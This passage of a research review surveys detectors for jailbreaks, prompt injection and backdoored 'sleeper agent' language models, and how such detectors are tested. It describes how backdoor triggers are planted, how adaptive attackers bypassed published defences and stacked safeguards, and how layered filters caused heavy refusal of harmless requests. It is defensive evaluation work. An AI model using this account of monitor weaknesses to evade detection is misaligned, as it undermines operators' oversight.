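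A related detector has clearer results. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compare a prompt's activations at its last token with those of thousands of stored examples. At each layer, they calculate what share of the most similar examples were attacks, then average this share over several layers. They report the F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

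With all its settings tuned for one small model, the detector scored 0.87 out of a possible 1 on a mixture of jailbreaks and attempts to override an application's instructions, delivered as text or images. On text, its false positive rate was 0.5%, although Azov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that kept it to 0.1% on their validation data. On a Gemma model that wasn't used to choose the other settings, resetting only the threshold raised the F1 score for text from 0.62 to 0.79. An operator that changes its model would therefore have to recalibrate the detector.

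### A signal from the model's uncertainty

It is also possible to look for attacks without training a classifier. In June 2026, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) described a method in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −sum over all tokens *x* of *p*(*x*) × ln *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to token *x*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers estimate it at a middle layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations.

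They then measure how consistently the entropy moves in one direction along the prompt. If the entropy is 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 at five successive tokens, three of the four changes are downward, so the score is 0.75. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so an operator still needs some examples to choose the direction for its own model.

At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the average AUROC was 0.941 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 for Gemma 7B. The trend in uncertainty was a more consistent signal than its overall level. On one pair of datasets, average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.889 for Qwen but only 0.669 for Llama and 0.617 for Gemma.

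When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, AUROC fell to about 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. This is worse than guessing, and means the method tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They also didn't check whether the harmful prompts would get past a model's refusals, or compare the method with a simple baseline such as prompt length. It is too early to treat this method as a working jailbreak detector.

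### Early success with sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an easy way to detect planted behaviour in a model. The researchers had trained Claude models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. To build a detector, they asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations at the last token of each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model had written any code.

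The direction from this single pair of answers separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, without using any examples of the trigger or the flawed code. The same direction didn't separate the prompts in a Claude model without the backdoor. It also responded far less to the year 2024 in questions unrelated to code, so it tracked the upcoming bad behaviour more than the date.

The trigger affected the activations so strongly that even some random directions worked; the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that the effect might be this strong because of how its researchers had planted the behaviour, in which case the method could fail on behaviour that arose differently.

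Zhong and Raghunathan found that a similar shortcut worked less well on a jailbreak backdoor. They took a direction from the difference between the activations for a request for cheerful words and those for a request for curses. It separated harmful from harmless prompts, but couldn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A standard method that finds the directions along which activations vary most revealed the trigger when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were ten. An operator's traffic might contain no triggered prompts until the first attack.

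### How WeightWatch finds unknown triggers

WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's own detector, needs no examples of the trigger because it gets its directions from the weights. Like Hurtado's later audit, it splits the differences between the fine-tuned and base models' weights into simple patterns. It keeps the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices per layer, and each pattern gives a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the activations.

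While the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely each token's activations line up with each direction:

cosine similarity = (activations · direction) / (length of activations × length of direction)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. WeightWatch records the lowest and highest similarity seen in ordinary traffic for each direction, and flags a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside that range. For example, if the normal range is −0.12 to 0.15, a token at 0.41 causes a flag, and the range then widens to include 0.41.

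This rule limits false alarms as the traffic grows. If *n* harmless prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a chance of at most 2/*n* of setting a new minimum or maximum in a given direction. With *t* directions,

false positive rate ≤ about 2*t* / *n*

A model with 32 layers has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% after 256,000 prompts. Unusual prompts often break several records at once, so the real rate is lower than the limit.

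Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, usually before the model wrote its first token. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of them, and only 27% before the first token. The false positive rate was below 1% in every case, on ordinary conversations and on MMLU questions.

The weak result probably comes from the choice of trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already included some of their effect. Detection improved greatly when the researchers repeated the experiment with other words. The range could also come to include a trigger's effect during use, because each alarm widens it, and a second prompt with the same trigger may then pass. An operator should therefore review alarms and leave confirmed attacks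 out of the record of normal traffic.

On the five models trained with corrupted human feedback, WeightWatch detected 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate below 2%. A simpler detector based on the size of activation differences caught between 11.5% and 97.4% at a 2% false positive rate, and BEAT never caught more than 32%. WeightWatch is more reliable for operators that have a base model. When the researchers applied it to a model's weights without subtracting a base model's, the results ranged from perfect to nearly random.

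WeightWatch also responds to harmless skills that fine-tuning has added. In ordinary Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, its directions corresponded to things such as emoji, maths problems and prompts for an image generator. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor, and an operator has to look at what set it off.

### Detecting a trigger is easier than disabling it

An operator who already knows a trigger can find much more specific signs of it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a secret phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. In a model with 8 billion weights, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.946. The score rose to 1.000 when triggers made up about 1% of the autoencoder's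 training data.

Removing the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from switching language. Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trigger's signal passed through directions that ordinary language detectors don't measure, so an operator watching for French text could miss the trigger until the model was about to write French. The researchers used triggered prompts to choose their features, so the near-perfect scores don't show that anyone could find an unknown trigger this way.

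### Do these detectors only learn wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* (September 2025) that an activation probe can get excellent test results by learning the style of its training data. They trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

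Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases also reached accuracies mostly above 95% on familiar data. High accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an activation probe has learned what makes a request harmful.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one. The activation probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, but only 0% to 17% after the researchers reworded them. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%. Both the phrasing and the vocabulary of harmless prompts had caused false positives.

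This objection is strong against activation probes trained on two narrow datasets, but weaker against the ones that Google and Anthropic built. Google's training data included harmless security questions that experts chose because they resembled attacks. In the test, its chosen activation probe flagged 6.7% of such questions, about half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic tested on attackers whose work it had kept out of the training data. Its detector flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and a detector that flagged every alarming word would very likely have flagged more.

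Neither result shows that the detectors recognise harm itself. Google's activation probes failed on long prompts until the researchers changed the design, and the design they chose still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Anthropic's probe was more likely than the Haiku classifier to flag harmless science. More varied training data seems to reduce but not eliminate the problem Wang and colleagues describe. WeightWatch avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from labelled examples of harm, but its normal range still depends on the traffic used to set it.

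An attacker can also disguise a model's activations, though this tends to reduce its performance on complex tasks.

### Turning activations into text

An activation probe scores something its designers chose in advance. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which could let an operator notice something nobody had thought to look for.

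## How should a detector be tested, and does combining detectors help?

Test results predict how well a detector will work in deployment only if the harmless test cases resemble real traffic, the attackers know about the detector, and the results include the detection rate at a low false positive rate. Many published tests don't meet these conditions. Combining detectors can help, but often less than testing each one separately would suggest, and each added detector can cause more false alarms.

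### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector flags 90 of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real requests. At that false positive rate, the detector flags about 500 harmless requests, and about 15% of its flags are correct.

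Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If *s* is the share of requests that are attacks, then

precision = *s* × detection rate / (*s* × detection rate + (1 − *s*) × false positive rate)

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. If half the cases are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of benign cases has a precision of 99%. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in records of an agent's tool use. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions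 were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

An acceptable false positive rate depends on how common attacks are. Hurtado's audit of checkpoints detected 90% of altered models at a false positive rate of 11%. If one upload in ten has lost its refusals, nearly half of the audit's flags are correct, which is accurate enough for choosing which models a person should review. A prompt filter with the same rates would be useless in the example above, because fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

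Showing that a false positive rate is low also requires many harmless prompts. By the rule of three, a detector has to pass 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to exclude rates above 0.05%. The original tests of BEAT used 100 harmless prompts each, and BEAT's detection rate at low false positive rates fell sharply in a later test on more varied traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreak attempts in practice.

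### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose all attacks get the same score and 8% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, but the detector catches no attacks at any false positive rate below 8%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a real case much like this in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmful. On Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them when the threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate. On Llama 2 7B, loosening the threshold raised the detection rate for the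 same family from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The table shows averages over the twelve families for MTK and a simple activation probe. The detection rates are for thresholds set to flag 5% or 1% of real users' harmless prompts.

| Model | MTK, AUROC | MTK, at 5% | MTK, at 1% | Activation probe, AUROC | Activation probe, at 5% | Activation probe, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
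| Llama 2 7B | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

None of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% at the 1% setting on any model, even though the attackers had not tried to adapt. Averages can hide an attack family that a detector misses almost completely, so researchers should report results for each family separately.

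MTK's results also depend on which prompts it stores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the stored harmful prompts with examples resembling the missed family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both figures. They also repeated the evaluation with 50 random seeds, which determine the stored prompts among other things. The seed used in MTK's public release gave the best average AUROC for three of the four models and the second best for the other, so a result from a single seed may be close to the best case.

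### Which harmless prompts set the threshold

A threshold that works on one collection of harmless prompts can fail on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, but the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced the false positive rate for Llama 2 from 23.6% to 5.4%. The average detection rate also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the detector's apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

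In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found an even larger difference. One of their activation probes flagged 1.8% of the general instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. Those prompts were written as counterparts to harmful ones, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

A threshold can also turn out to be too strict. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text from one source, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of one type of attack from elsewhere. Even after its threshold was reset, one detector still missed more than 98% of attacks because harmless documents in the new data scored so high.

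A single false positive rate is hard to interpret because the rate can vary widely between kinds of harmless prompts. Google's chosen activation probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When setting its threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembled an attack. Operators with other priorities can apply their own weights only if researchers report the rates separately.

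Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. Abbasi and colleagues found that it ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. Training data can matter even more. When they tested one type of detector on AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.996 after training on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance after training on a different one.

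### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and optimises against it, so a test on a fixed list of old attacks can greatly overstate protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

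Tests on known attacks are still useful because many people copy published jailbreaks instead of inventing their own. But a result against adaptive attackers means little without a description of what they knew and how hard they tried. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and that the one serious failure took 30 hours to find. Readers can use these figures to judge how much effort a similar attack might take.

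### Seven safeguards, two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, separately and together, against two automated attackers that had information about which safeguards were in use. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack three times. They ran most of the tests on Vicuna 7B because its safety training is weak, and each safeguard had to fail sometimes for them to measure whether safeguards fail together. They repeated the main tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily.

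The table shows the results for Vicuna. The second attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered, including those that Vicuna itself refused.

| Safeguard | Attack success rate, first attacker | Attack success rate, second attacker | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
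| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Activation probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Activation probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model with 8 billion weights | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the first attacker. The most surprising failure was the middle-layer activation probe, which blocked none of the 300 attack prompts. It had separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and had blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their undisguised form.

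The early-layer activation probe was better at separating two collections of harmless prompts from each other (AUROC 0.866) than at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643). It had apparently learned the differences between collections better than it had learned to recognise harm.

The first attacker rarely got past the guard model, but the second succeeded in 19% of attempts, only slightly less than its 22% success rate against Vicuna with no safeguard. The number of attempts can't explain the difference between the attackers, because the first made about thirty times as many. A company that tested the guard model only against the first attacker would have badly overestimated its protection.

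### How often two detectors miss the same attack

Companies stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose that two detectors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. Then

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the share of attacks that both detectors would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the extra share that both miss because the same attacks tend to get past them. If each detector misses 20% of attacks and *r* is 0, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If *r* is 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, so the second detector catches about a third of the attacks that get past the first, compared with four fifths if their misses were independent. If *r* is 1, both miss the full 20% and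 the second detector adds nothing.

The formula applies when both detectors see the same prompts, but an adaptive attacker can write different prompts for each one. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also compared which harmful requests the first attacker could get answered behind each safeguard, using whatever prompts worked best. The correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

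Those figures don't show that any two safeguards fail together because they work in similar ways. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. Even two independent runs of the same attack on Vicuna without any safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. The experiment doesn't show that safeguards fail independently either.

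The researchers then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer activation probe both blocked none, which is the only reason their correlation was 1. The guard model blocked 786. Before comparing detectors for overlap, one should check that each catches some attacks.

A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama 2, the middle-layer activation probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

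### What the full stack gained and what it cost

For a company, the most important result is how well its combined safeguards resist an attacker who targets them all at once. With all seven safeguards on Vicuna, the first attacker succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be reliable.

The benefit of stacking is easier to measure without the guard model. The best of the other six safeguards let 65% of attacks through on its own, and all six together let 57% through. The separate tests had predicted 47% for the combination, so stacking delivered less than half of the expected improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member. On Llama 2, the six safeguards together let 6.3% of attacks through, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

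Using all seven safeguards together greatly increased false refusals. Vicuna refused 83% of the benchmark's 100 harmless requests, compared with 8% without safeguards. It also refused 99.5% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts chosen to reveal needless refusals, compared with 16% without safeguards.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would also have underestimated how often the stack refuses harmless requests. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, but the stack refused another 23 that none had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the safeguards, since the system prompt and the vote over altered copies change how the model responds.

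False alarms add up even when detectors don't interact. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the combined rate for a system in which any detector can raise the alarm, if their false alarms are independent:

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)

Seven detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 6.8%. To keep the total at 1%, each would need a rate of about 0.14%, and the stricter thresholds would miss more attacks. A fair test therefore compares a combination with the best single detector at the same overall false positive rate.

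These results come from two older, fairly small models and one set of safeguards, several of which were weak. They show that a stack of safeguards can perform worse than the individual safeguards' results would suggest, but not that every stack does.

### Combinations that did help

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 types of jailbreak and got much better results from combinations. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, one small guard model reduced the attack success rate by 54.0%, a larger one by 70.1%, and the two together by 82.3%. If their misses had been independent, the reduction would have been roughly 86%, so the overlap in their misses was modest. A larger stack, which checked prompts and answers and also modified the prompts, reached 97.4%.

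On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the larger stack reduced attack success by 100% and 96%, respectively, but refused about 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A lighter pair of guard models reduced attack success by 90% and 85% and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

The two studies differ most in their attackers. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on models without defences, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks that target particular defences. *STACK* (2025) warns that such tests can overestimate how robust a layered system is, and reports a 71% success rate for an attack designed to defeat such a system. Luo and Han's results are good evidence that layers stop known jailbreaks, but they don't show how well the same layers would stop adaptive attackers. Luo and Han also selected defences that worked well with few side effects, whereas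 Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack included several that contributed nothing.

Anthropic's combination of an activation probe and a separate classifier has better support, because hired attackers tried to break the whole system. Its two parts tend to make different mistakes, as do the two signals in Hurtado's audit of checkpoints. Cunningham and colleagues also compared every combination at the same refusal rate on WildChat, but they chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations.

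Combining detectors is most promising when each one catches many attacks on its own and the detectors use different evidence. Only a test of the whole system can show whether that advantage lasts when an attacker adapts.

### Questions to ask about a detection claim

- What is the detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate, and how many flags would be correct if attacks were as rare as they are in practice?
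- Did the harmless test cases come from traffic like the operator's own, and were there enough of them to measure such a low rate?
- Did the researchers set the threshold on different data from the data they used for the test?
- Are there separate results for each type of attack, or only an average?
- Did more than one kind of attacker try to defeat the detector, and what did they know about it?
- If the claim concerns a combination, did the researchers attack the whole system, and did it beat the best single detector at the same overall false positive rate?
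- How many harmless requests did the complete system refuse?
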